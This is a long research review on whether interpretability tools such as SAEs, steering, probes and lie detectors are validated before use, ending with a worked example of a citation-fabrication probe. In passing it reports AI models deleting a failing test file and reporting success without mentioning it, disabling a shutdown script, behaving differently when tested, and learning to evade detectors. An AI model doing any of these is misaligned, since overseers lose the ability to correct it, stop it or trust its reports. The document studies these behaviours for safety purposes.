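None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two models under study and three families of predictor, even after attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better. The tools did help in some cases. For example, when misleading names in a piece of code led a model to make a mistake, the verbalizer revealed the misunderstanding. In other cases the tools missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one. Their descriptions usually covered the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which were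 already in the transcript, but hardly ever the connection between them.

Karvonen and colleagues caution that the behaviours in system cards are often more complex, and that a tool might detect concealment even if it can't predict how changing the prompt would affect the model. But they argue that many statements about a model's beliefs imply a prediction. If a system card reports that a model considered its workaround for a permission check legitimate, readers will infer that it would have stopped had it known otherwise. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

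They add that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone. In one case from Mythos Preview, the model had to fix some failing tests without modifying any test files. It deleted a test file that its changes had broken, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer produced phrases about being graded, although the model had written nothing about it. The SAE latents showed no sign of such thoughts, which Anthropic attributed to limitations of the SAE. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of grading had influenced the deletion. But an auditor with only the transcript would already have had reason to suspect that they had, because the instructions had told the model that most of its reward depended on making the failing tests pass.

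## Why methods are adopted before the evidence

Engineers used attribution maps, causal tracing, SAEs and lie detectors in practice before anyone had thoroughly tested them for those uses. This may be partly because conferences reward new methods more than tests of old ones, engineers choose whatever is easiest to use, and plausible explanations seem to need no checking. Researchers can also grow attached to a technique, while laws, customers and safety worries create demand before a validated method exists. Surveys and experiments support some of these reasons, but others are based only on researchers' recollections or guesses about incentives.

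### What conferences publish

If researchers get more credit for inventing methods than for testing them, methods will accumulate faster than tests. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, looked for signs of this in 617 papers on explaining or interpreting models. All came from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability, and only 11% included a user study.

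The researchers searched abstracts for words such as "interpretable" and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to discard papers that were mainly about something else. They then had Gemini answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each remaining paper claimed. To check its answers, they worked through 25 randomly chosen paper-question pairs by hand and agreed with Gemini on 22 of them (88%).

That is a small sample of more than 12,000 answers, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. This uncertainty matters most for rare findings. If no paper had run a user study but Gemini wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of them, the survey would have reported 12%, which is about what it did report. Gemini probably made fewer errors on this question, since a user study is easy to recognise. The finding that most papers propose new methods is safer, because random errors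 on this scale could not turn a minority into 77%.

These figures describe what researchers publish, so they are only indirect evidence of why engineers adopt methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues did not count new methods in other branches of machine learning, where the share may be just as high. Researchers claimed to show a practical benefit, such as finding a bug, in 76% of the papers and to test faithfulness in 56%. Moshkovitz and colleagues used Gemini to record these claims but not to assess them.

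ROME's inventors published good results for their model-editing method, but other researchers later showed that the tests had been easy. Conferences may therefore contribute to early adoption by accepting methods based on their inventors' tests, years before other people run harder ones. The survey is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

Conference reviewers are probably not the only obstacle. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account of how the survey came about, Srinivas (2026) recalls helping to organise a 2023 workshop for practical uses of explanations. Few researchers submitted any, although a paper on making solar cells stood out. Srinivas and colleagues wondered whether the successes were hidden inside companies, and partly for that reason they later surveyed people who use the methods.

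Failures may also have been slow to appear in print. When researchers first began comparing SAEs with simpler methods on a large scale, they could cite three earlier papers in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, each based on a single example, and they knew of only one paper with a negative result. An engineer who read everything available would have found more encouragement than warning, because few people had tested whether SAEs helped.

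### What is easy to use

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had applied explanation methods to existing models. They asked each respondent to describe a recent project and allowed more than one answer to a question.

| Question | Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you choose this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 18 (52.9%) |
| | Popular | 16 (47.1%) |
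| | Backed by rigorous research and testing | 10 (29.4%) |
| | Friendly interface for the end user | 8 (23.5%) |
| How did you check that the explanations were correct? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 (44.1%) |
| | Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 (38.2%) |
| | Used a quantitative measure | 12 (35.3%) |
| | Ran a user study | 4 (11.8%) |
| | Did not check | 8 (23.5%) |

Respondents cited convenience and popularity more often than research backing, but only eight people separated first place from third. About 70% of respondents were academics and only six worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of how companies choose. About three quarters said the method had helped them moderately or significantly, but Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

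The answers about popularity are hard to reconcile with the methods people used. The respondents' 24 mentions of attribution methods covered 16 different techniques. If most people were choosing methods because they were popular, their choices should have overlapped more. Perhaps "popular" meant popular among their own colleagues, or perhaps many methods are popular. About a quarter of the respondents said they hadn't known which method to choose, and in that position an easy installation or a familiar name may be the only basis for choosing.

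Convenience can be a good reason to adopt a method. Google's misuse probes are useful largely because they take so little compute to run. A tool that takes an afternoon to try is also quick to test, provided its user knows how. But 15 of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Of the eight who had not checked, five expected their explanations to be right because the explanations matched what they already believed.

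### Explanations that look right

That habit had already shown up in an experiment. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two explanation tools, either the SHAP code library or InterpretML, which builds models simple enough for a person to plot each input's effect separately.

The participants examined a model that used 1994 US census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, because software often fills in missing values this way. The model learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be high earners, and the tools showed a clear spike at that age.

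Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were public and widely used, and one said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

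Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and tools. They asked what the score on one axis of each plot meant. Only 5.6% described it accurately for plots that explained a single prediction, and 1.9% did for the other two kinds of plot. About half showed no understanding, and many thought the scores were the model's predictions.

The researchers also showed about half the participants some plots with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. Participants who saw these plots had less confidence in the model, so they were paying some attention to them. But they rated the explanations as no less reasonable than the other participants did, and they were about as willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, only about a third of participants gave deployment a neutral or low rating.

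There is strong evidence that people misread these tools, but weaker evidence that explanations make people deploy models too readily. Every participant saw some kind of explanation, and some may have approved of the model because its accuracy was good. The dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues did include people who saw no explanation, and it found that explanations made people slightly more doubtful of a faulty model. The evidence that people are drawn to well-known tools is also weaker, since it comes from a few participants' comments and the researchers did not vary how popular the tools appeared.

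Experience helped a little. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and gave lower ratings for deployment. But experience was only weakly correlated with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27), and some experienced participants relied on intuition and saw nothing wrong with the rearranged plots. Training might therefore reduce the problem, but an engineering team can't assume that its senior members will avoid it.

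### Taste and past effort

People who invent and improve methods understand them much better than Kaur's participants did, but they have their own reasons to delay a hard test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results for SAEs as detectors in their 2025 update. They wrote that they and much of the field had already invested heavily in SAEs. They speculated that the field had over-invested, because so much of the work made sense mainly if SAEs were going to transform the rest of interpretability, which by then seemed unlikely.

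The DeepMind team later described its mistakes in working on SAEs, which had taken up much of 2024. It had judged SAEs by how well they rebuilt activations from a limited number of latents. This measure was easy to calculate and improve, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team felt that it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make a model's activations interpretable, and far more from trying them on practical tasks.

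The team also sees a strong bias among interpretability researchers, itself included, towards exciting and elaborate techniques. It contrasts this with one of its own investigations, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems on a computer that was due to shut it down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to prioritise shutdown, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models still resisted after the same change, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

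Kantamneni and colleagues give a more concrete example of how enthusiasm can distort a comparison. Several uses of SAEs looked promising to them until they found simple methods with similar results. One of these uses was classifying a text from the activations at all of its words. SAE probes that read only the last word beat the standard probes on 2.2% of datasets, and letting the SAE probes read the whole text raised this to 19.6%. But the standard probes were still reading only the last word. When the standard probes could also use the whole text, the SAE probes won on 8.7% of datasets.

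The researchers had wanted SAEs to perform best. A team that stopped looking for baselines at 19.6% could have accurately reported a ninefold improvement. This could happen with any new method, because its inventors have usually spent much more time improving it than improving its rival.

All of this is testimony from people who know the work well, and it doesn't measure how common the problem is. DeepMind's team says it finds this hard to judge. The two accounts also overlap, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda belonged to both research teams. Both teams published results they had not hoped for, and DeepMind moved people to other work. This is some evidence against a strong version of the theory, in which past effort keeps researchers committed to a failing method. Past effort may do more to delay the first hard test than to make researchers ignore its result.

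### Demand from law, business and safety

Some people need explanations whether or not a reliable method exists. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons. In a 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that this duty applied however complex their algorithms were. A lender could not defend itself by saying that it didn't understand its own model, and it could not tick the closest reason on a standard form if the model had used a different one.

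This legal duty created demand for explanations. A lender with a complex model could try to meet it with an attribution method such as SHAP, by listing the inputs that lowered the applicant's score the most. The bureau warned in a footnote that such methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. The law did not permit a lender to use a model if the lender couldn't give accurate reasons for its decisions.

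Accuracy matters because one purpose of the notice is to tell people what they could improve, and an unfaithful explanation leads them to improve the wrong thing. Suppose a lender's attribution method gives low income as the reason for a refusal, when the model relied on a short credit history. The applicant finds a better-paid job, applies again, and is refused again.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew this circular along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives general reasons, including lighter burdens on business and less enforcement, and says the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". The duty to give reasons still applies because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, but Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal news site, does not list this duty among the three main changes. The CFPB's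 official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, still covers how lenders notify applicants of a refusal. Lenders therefore need explanations as much as before, but the bureau's explicit warning to validate them is no longer in force.

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk AI systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An organisation might be able to supply some of this from its own records, without looking inside the model.

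These laws create a need, but how much they explain early adoption is uncertain. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only three of the 34 respondents named compliance with regulations as a goal, while 18 named debugging. Most respondents were academics, who are not required to write to rejected loan applicants, so a survey of banks might give very different results.

Commercial pressure is an even more speculative explanation, since it is a guess based on incentives. Companies such as Goodfire build their business on interpretability, and a company that sells a method has an incentive to present it as ready. Commercial pressure also can't explain the spread of SHAP, which anyone could download for free.

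AI safety researchers are under time pressure to use methods before they are validated. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that researchers should learn to understand models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic faced a small version of this problem later that year, when it used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, although nobody had validated steering for that purpose. DeepMind researchers who later discussed the case could not think of a method they expected to work better.

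An auditor in that position can use an uncertain method or none, and using none also has risks. But urgency can also favour earlier testing over early adoption. DeepMind's team argues that, because very powerful AI may arrive soon, researchers should test methods on measurable tasks earlier, so that they don't spend their remaining time on ones that fail.

### The case for using methods early

Early adoption may be how engineers find out what works, although the explanations so far treat it as a mistake. Moshkovitz and colleagues set out a version of this view before rejecting it. Quick experiments can give useful insights years before anyone agrees on definitions, and deep learning advanced through methods that worked before researchers had a theory of why.

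They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress. Anyone could see whether a new network made better predictions on a shared benchmark, whereas interpretability researchers have no agreed way to tell whether an explanation has improved. This reply is good when the product is an explanation for a person to read, but weaker when someone can count the errors. For example, an engineer can see that a misuse probe missed an attack, or that an edited model still gives the old answer to a quiz question.

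Researchers can learn a lot from trying a method that fails. When Smith and colleagues tried SAEs as detectors, they were surprised by how well an ordinary probe worked, and they suggested using such probes for monitoring that takes little compute, as Google now does in Gemini. The trial took some researchers' time, but they probably would not have learned as much by waiting for a better theory of what SAEs find.

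On this view, early use does harm only when somebody mistakes trying a method for proof that it works. That distinction is sound, but people don't reliably make it. Most people Kaur and colleagues surveyed were willing to deploy the model after seeing plots that few of them could read. A rejected loan applicant who gets a letter listing three reasons can't tell that the reasons came from an untested method.

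Experts can lose the distinction between an exploratory result and a measurement when they repeat one another's work. DeepMind's researchers cited Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 as an example of practical interpretability, and wrote that it had revealed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%. Only the most effective steering directions had produced that figure. The researchers mentioned in a footnote that the steering itself might have caused the misbehaviour, though they thought this unlikely. A reader who saw only the main text would have mistaken the strongest result of an exploratory test for a measurement of the model.

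## Whether success in use can replace validation

Good results from an interpretability method count as validation if they come from a fair test of the job the method is used for, under realistic conditions. But often the test only resembles the job, or people treat a good result as proof that their explanation of the model is correct. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give success in those cases, and about what interpretability research should aim for.

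### Judging methods by results

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the team chooses a proxy task that it can measure on today's models and that should track the goal. In this example, the task is to suppress the difference in a current model that behaves differently when tested. The team considers a proxy task good if success would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star.

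They then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering, and develop new methods only if those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives two reasons for this approach. An objective task makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves about whether an insight is true, and a North Star helps them choose insights that are also useful.

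A proxy task can also test understanding. Researchers supervised by the DeepMind team compared a model trained to reason step by step with the original model it was built from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered its approach. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the original model continued fairly well. They suspected that it could already reconsider but was bad at detecting when to do so. To test this, they let the original model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. Together, the two models recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

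Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 for an engineer's standard, by which an interpretation is good to the extent that it is useful. A tool should therefore be competitive at a job people need done, such as predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs, guiding edits to its behaviour, or replacing it with something simpler. Suppose a neuron in an image classifier seems to represent dogs. If it responded more to dogs than to other images, Casper would consider that weak evidence. He would be more impressed if removing the neuron stopped the classifier from recognising dogs, including in unfamiliar kinds of pictures, and changed nothing else.

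Casper also wants researchers to report average or worst cases, because hand-picked examples favour tools that work well only in their best cases. He and his colleagues planted 12 hidden triggers in an image classifier and used nine methods to generate pictures that might reveal them. People then tried to identify each trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better methods, they were right less than half the time on average, although some triggers were much easier to identify than others.

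### Agreeing on the goal first

Moshkovitz and colleagues doubt that researchers can be guided by results when they have not agreed on what counts as a good one. They expect that, without a signal like deep learning's shared benchmarks, a stream of new explanation methods will add to the confusion.

They want researchers to define what an explanation is for and then test whether it serves that purpose. For example, a saliency map might correctly highlight a lesion in a mammogram that the radiologist has already found. The map could be faithful to the model without helping with diagnosis or treatment. Counterfactual explanations have a clearer definition, since they give the smallest change to an input that would change the decision. Anyone with access to the model can make that change and check whether the decision changes. But a loan applicant can't use even a correct counterfactual if it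 requires being ten years younger.

Some researchers object that current methods are too flawed to build foundations on. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean goals and tests, which would apply to future methods too. Others object that quick experiments help people sooner. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations reduce wasted effort and lead to larger advances in the long run. Only the later results of both approaches could confirm that forecast.

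In practice, Moshkovitz and colleagues' position is close to DeepMind's. They want evidence that an automatic score, such as the brevity of an explanation, predicts how well people do a real task. DeepMind's team reached a similar conclusion after spending the first half of 2024 on reconstruction scores for SAEs. The main difference is that DeepMind's team is willing to start with one measurable task, while Moshkovitz and colleagues want clearer shared goals so that results from many tasks can be combined.

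Researchers could settle this by checking whether a method's success on one proxy task predicts its success on others. If it does, they have a usable signal without agreed definitions. Karvonen and colleagues' experiment suggests it does not. They chose tools that had helped in auditing games, and none improved predictions about behaviour that nobody had planted. That is only one comparison, and the two tasks differed in several ways.

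### The case for open-ended science

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to Google DeepMind that this way of choosing projects could prevent the most important discoveries. If researchers always ask how a project will have an impact within ten years, they may avoid questions they would otherwise pursue out of curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had worked them out. Ngo wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and that would let people know in advance whether a safety method will work.

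Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from practical steps of the kind Ngo was criticising. Ngo later clarified that his harshest remarks were mainly about other areas of AI safety, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than those. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to continue it. The team thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer such work, though it admits this is hard to judge.

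Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) replied to Nanda with the story of Galileo's telescope. Galileo first showed the Venetian Senate how to see ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the post.

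The senators could check what they had seen of a ship once it arrived, so Galileo had reason to trust the telescope before he looked at things nobody could visit. Few interpretability methods have had a comparable check. Bau's examples of fundamental research include the ROME paper, which he co-wrote. Its explanation of how models store facts lost much of its support when other researchers tested whether it helped them choose where to edit a model. A practical test can therefore correct a scientific claim, even one made out of curiosity.

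Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, makes a more practical case for understanding. An engineer who fixes software by changing settings until it works doesn't know what might break it again. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it will fail on a new kind of model. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI and was giving a personal opinion, also disputes that ambitious research lacks feedback. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations and measure how much worse the model performs. Gao says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests.

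A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the full goal is attainable. A large model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could overturn the answer. If Gao would settle for less certainty, the commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic.

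Understanding has sometimes become useful later. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, led to better designs for another type of model. But a list of successes doesn't show how often open-ended research produces useful results. To compare it with proxy tasks, somebody would have to follow a set of projects from the start, including the ones that failed.

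A 2026 blog post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, predicts that projects that study a model's internals will disappear if practical results decide which projects continue. Studying the internals takes extra work, yet pragmatists compare the results with those of easier methods that ignore them. A project that performed worse than a prompt would look like a failure, even if researchers learned something about the model from it. DeepMind's team partly answers this concern by insisting on baselines mainly for projects that propose a method. A project that aims at understanding can be tested with a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

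Jack Lindsey, whose small team at Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested, works somewhere between these positions. According to Google DeepMind, his team picks an interesting question, explores it freely with many tools, and finds an objective task useful mainly as a final check. One project began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a definite goal, the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. They asked only afterwards whether keeping the model's activations high along that direction would make it harder to jailbreak.

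DeepMind's team thinks an early proxy task might have stopped this project from making progress, but it still advises most researchers to look for a test after about two weeks. In its view, Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models with a lot left to find. Free exploration may work less well for people without those advantages.

### When several explanations fit

People often take a successful intervention as evidence for the explanation that suggested it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much less likely the intervention would be to work if the explanation were wrong. Suppose an edit has a 95% chance of working if a layer stores a fact, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Success then multiplies the odds that the layer stores the fact by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the edit had only a 10% chance of working when the layer didn't store the fact, success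 would multiply the odds by 9.5. ROME's edits worked well at almost every layer, so their success was weak evidence of where the model stored facts.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason for caution about steering. For a small push of strength α along a direction v, the change in the model's output is approximately

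αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other direction v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and adding v₀ to the steering vector changes nothing in the output. As an invented example, suppose a model has two activations and its honesty depends on their sum. Adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or (5, −3) raises the sum by 2 in each case. One researcher might conclude that the first activation represents honesty, and another that the second does.

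Their experiments used two small language models and five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Adding random perpendicular directions to the steering vectors changed the measured traits by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other. They treat changes below 0.2 as negligible, but such a small effect isn't surprising, since a random direction usually has little effect in a space with thousands of dimensions.

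They also compared steering vectors from two methods. In one case the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54), yet their effects on sentiment differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This could mean that very different directions steer equally well, or that neither vector had much effect. The second explanation is plausible because one method finds a line of greatest variation but not which way to push along it. The mathematics is also limited because it relies on a linear approximation and J varies from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

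*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted competing explanations for networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The two procedures always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

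The researchers found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. Each had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also took two candidate procedures and searched for places where the network might carry them out. To check a match, they changed an intermediate value in the procedure and the corresponding activations in the network, then compared the outputs. Both procedures had perfect matches, 159 in total.

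The median number of rival interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, which suggests that a model with many tasks may have fewer rival interpretations. Nobody can count the interpretations of a large language model this way, but the researchers did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem doesn't seem confined to XOR.

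Méloux and colleagues accept that people who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. An engineer can use any steering vector that works. But the engineer needs the right explanation to settle questions on which competing explanations disagree, such as which part of the model to remove or whether the steering will still work after further training. To choose between the explanations, researchers need an experiment whose result depends on which one is right. Hase and colleagues ran one for ROME when they compared edits at the layers identified by causal tracing with edits at other layers. If no available experiment can distinguish the explanations, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

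### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to written admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score extremely well on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception.

Even an honest team can over-optimise by trying many versions of a method and keeping the best. Suppose the versions of a detector average 80 points on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 4. If a share s of the variation reflects real ability and the rest comes from quirks of the benchmark, the score to expect in use is

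80 + s × (benchmark score − 80)

assuming that both parts follow a normal distribution. The best of 100 versions will score about 90 on the benchmark. If s is one half, it should score about 85 in use. With 10,000 versions, the best benchmark score rises to about 95 and the expected real score to only about 88. More searching still helps a little, but the benchmark exaggerates the improvement more and more.

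A team can detect this kind of drift with a new test it didn't use to choose the method. Cooney and colleagues did this for lie detectors by replacing prompted lies with trained ones, and the Apollo probe's performance fell almost to chance. If the original score keeps rising while scores on new tests stay flat, the proxy has probably stopped tracking the goal. But good scores on both don't prove that the proxy still tracks the goal, because the tests may share a weakness. If the goal concerns future models, the team can't make the final comparison until those models exist.

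DeepMind's team recommends regularly looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the North Star. Lindsey's practice adds a useful safeguard. In the steering experiments, his team tried to make the model less aware of being tested. Choosing the steering that produced the most misbehaviour would have been a mistake, because the researchers could then no longer have used the amount of misbehaviour as evidence of what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test. The safeguard still leaves researchers some choice, since several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. A researcher who tries them all and reports the most dramatic result is still selecting for misbehaviour.

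Training a model against a detector can cause a more serious failure, because the model may learn to avoid detection while continuing to misbehave. A commenter on Gao's post argues that this limits how useful any detector can be, and that a deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead. Developers could test this on model organisms by training some against a detector, repairing others using an explanation of the flaw, and comparing how much misbehaviour remains on tests that use neither the detector nor the explanation.

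### When a detector's score is enough

For some jobs, an engineer needs only the error rates. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user just wants to know whether to rely on an output. Google's misuse probes are similar, because people can read the flagged requests and judge whether the probes were right. Error rates are enough as long as the labels are reliable, the test cases resemble those in use, and somebody keeps checking for new kinds of mistakes.

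The number of test cases also limits what a company can conclude from a score. If a detector catches all of 300 known attacks, its miss rate could still be 1%, since a detector with that rate would catch all 300 about 5% of the time. The company would need to test the detector on about 300,000 attacks, with no misses, to show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100,000. Nobody has that many examples of rare and catastrophic behaviour, so a company has to rely partly on other reasons to expect the detector to work.

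An explanation could supply that reason, but only if it improves predictions about where the detector will fail. Researchers at DeepMind expected probes built from interpretable latents to perform better on unfamiliar prompts, but they performed worse. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that some lie detectors were responding to disobedience, and correctly predicted that these detectors would miss lies the model was instructed to tell. To make that prediction, they needed to know what the detectors responded to, but not how the model computed it.

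A direct test would give two groups of engineers a detector's scores, but give only one group an explanation of how the detector works. Each group would predict how the detector will perform on new kinds of data before anyone runs it on that data. If the explanation doesn't improve the predictions, the engineers would be better off collecting more test cases.

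## How to validate a method for a given role

An engineer can use ten steps to test whether an interpretability method is fit for a job. Most would have exposed faults that later tests found in attribution maps, model edits, sparse autoencoders or lie detectors. The order of the steps and the signs of failure are a synthesis of those results, and none of the published proposals discussed below includes all ten.

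| Step | What to choose | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the role and a claim | What the method will do, where, and how well | No result would count against the claim |
| 2. Run a null test | What to scramble: the labels, the model or the method | The method still finds as much as before |
| 3. Compare with the simplest rival | The rival, and how much tuning both get | The rival does as well |
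| 4. Score against ground truth | Planted cases, independently checked ones, or both | The method finds planted cases but misses natural ones |
| 5. Test under expected shifts | The changes that real use will bring | Performance falls below the claim on one of them |
| 6. Fix the threshold on separate data | How to weigh misses against false alarms | Error rates on new data are much worse |
| 7. For edits and steering, measure side effects | Other behaviours to test, and how much harm to accept | A random change works as well, or the harm exceeds the limit |
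| 8. For tools people read, run a blind trial | The decision to measure | Users do no better than without the tool |
| 9. Set the result that would end the tool's use | What to monitor, and the cut-off | Nobody collects the data that would reveal it |
| 10. Recheck when the model changes | Which changes require new tests | The tool no longer meets the claim |

An invented example illustrates the steps, and only the numbers attributed to named sources are real. A company sells a writing assistant built on an open language model. Each day, the assistant drafts literature reviews containing 100,000 references, 20,000 of them to papers that don't exist. The company can look up references in a database of published papers, which allows only 30,000 queries a day. A team wants to train a probe that reads the model's activations and flags the references to look up.

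### A claim and a null test

The company's fabrication rate of 20% is realistic. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for references and found fabrication rates between 11.4% and 56.8%.

The team first has to decide what counts as a fabricated citation. Giving the wrong year for a real paper is a different error from citing an imaginary paper, and a probe that detects one error may miss the other. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, trained separate probes to detect errors in five parts of a reference: the authors, title, venue, year and DOI (a permanent identifier). Each probe had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own part, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on the other parts, which is close to guessing.

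The team therefore counts a reference as fabricated only if the cited work doesn't exist. The team claims that, with at most 30,000 lookups a day, the probe will catch at least 80% of the fabricated references, and at least 5 percentage points more than a simpler method would. If the team had claimed only that the probe detects when the model is making things up, it could have counted almost any result as a success.

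The team then runs its procedure on a case where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance results, so some of them seemed to respond. The paper similarly reports that a probe trained on the activations of a language model with random weights still predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive.

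For its own null test, the team shuffles the labels and retrains the probe 20 times. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

The real probe has an AUC of 0.93 and no shuffled run exceeds 0.53, so p is 1/21, just under the usual limit of 0.05. But the team also trains a probe on a copy of the model with random weights, and that probe reaches 0.78. A random network's activations still depend on the words in its input, so the wording alone must be enough to identify many of the fabricated references. The company could still use the probe, because it only needs the flags to be right, but the result suggests that a classifier that uses only the text might work almost as well.

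### A fair rival and reliable labels

Naser built such a classifier. It had an AUC of 0.876, or 0.834 when tested on a model left out of its training data.

Looking up every reference would be better than either. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a system that searches databases and the web, and that caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated citations from real conference submissions. But when Badalova and Mayr (2026) evaluated five lookup tools in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, errors in extracting references and gaps in the databases limited the tools' performance. Still, the company has a use for the probe only as long as it can't look up every reference.

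The team compares the probe with a text classifier on a first batch of 1,000 references, allowing each the same number of lookups. It has tried 200 versions of the probe but only one version of the classifier, with default settings. The best probe catches 85% of the fabricated references and the classifier 67%. When the team tries 200 versions of the classifier too, the best one catches 75%, so almost half of the probe's apparent 18-point lead came from the extra tuning.

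To establish the ground truth, the team independently checks references that the assistant wrote. The team could instead plant false references, as Li and colleagues did when they made 2,450 test citations from real ones, altering some in controlled ways so that they knew the right answer for each. But the assistant would not have written the planted references, and its activations might differ when it reads someone else's fake than when it writes its own.

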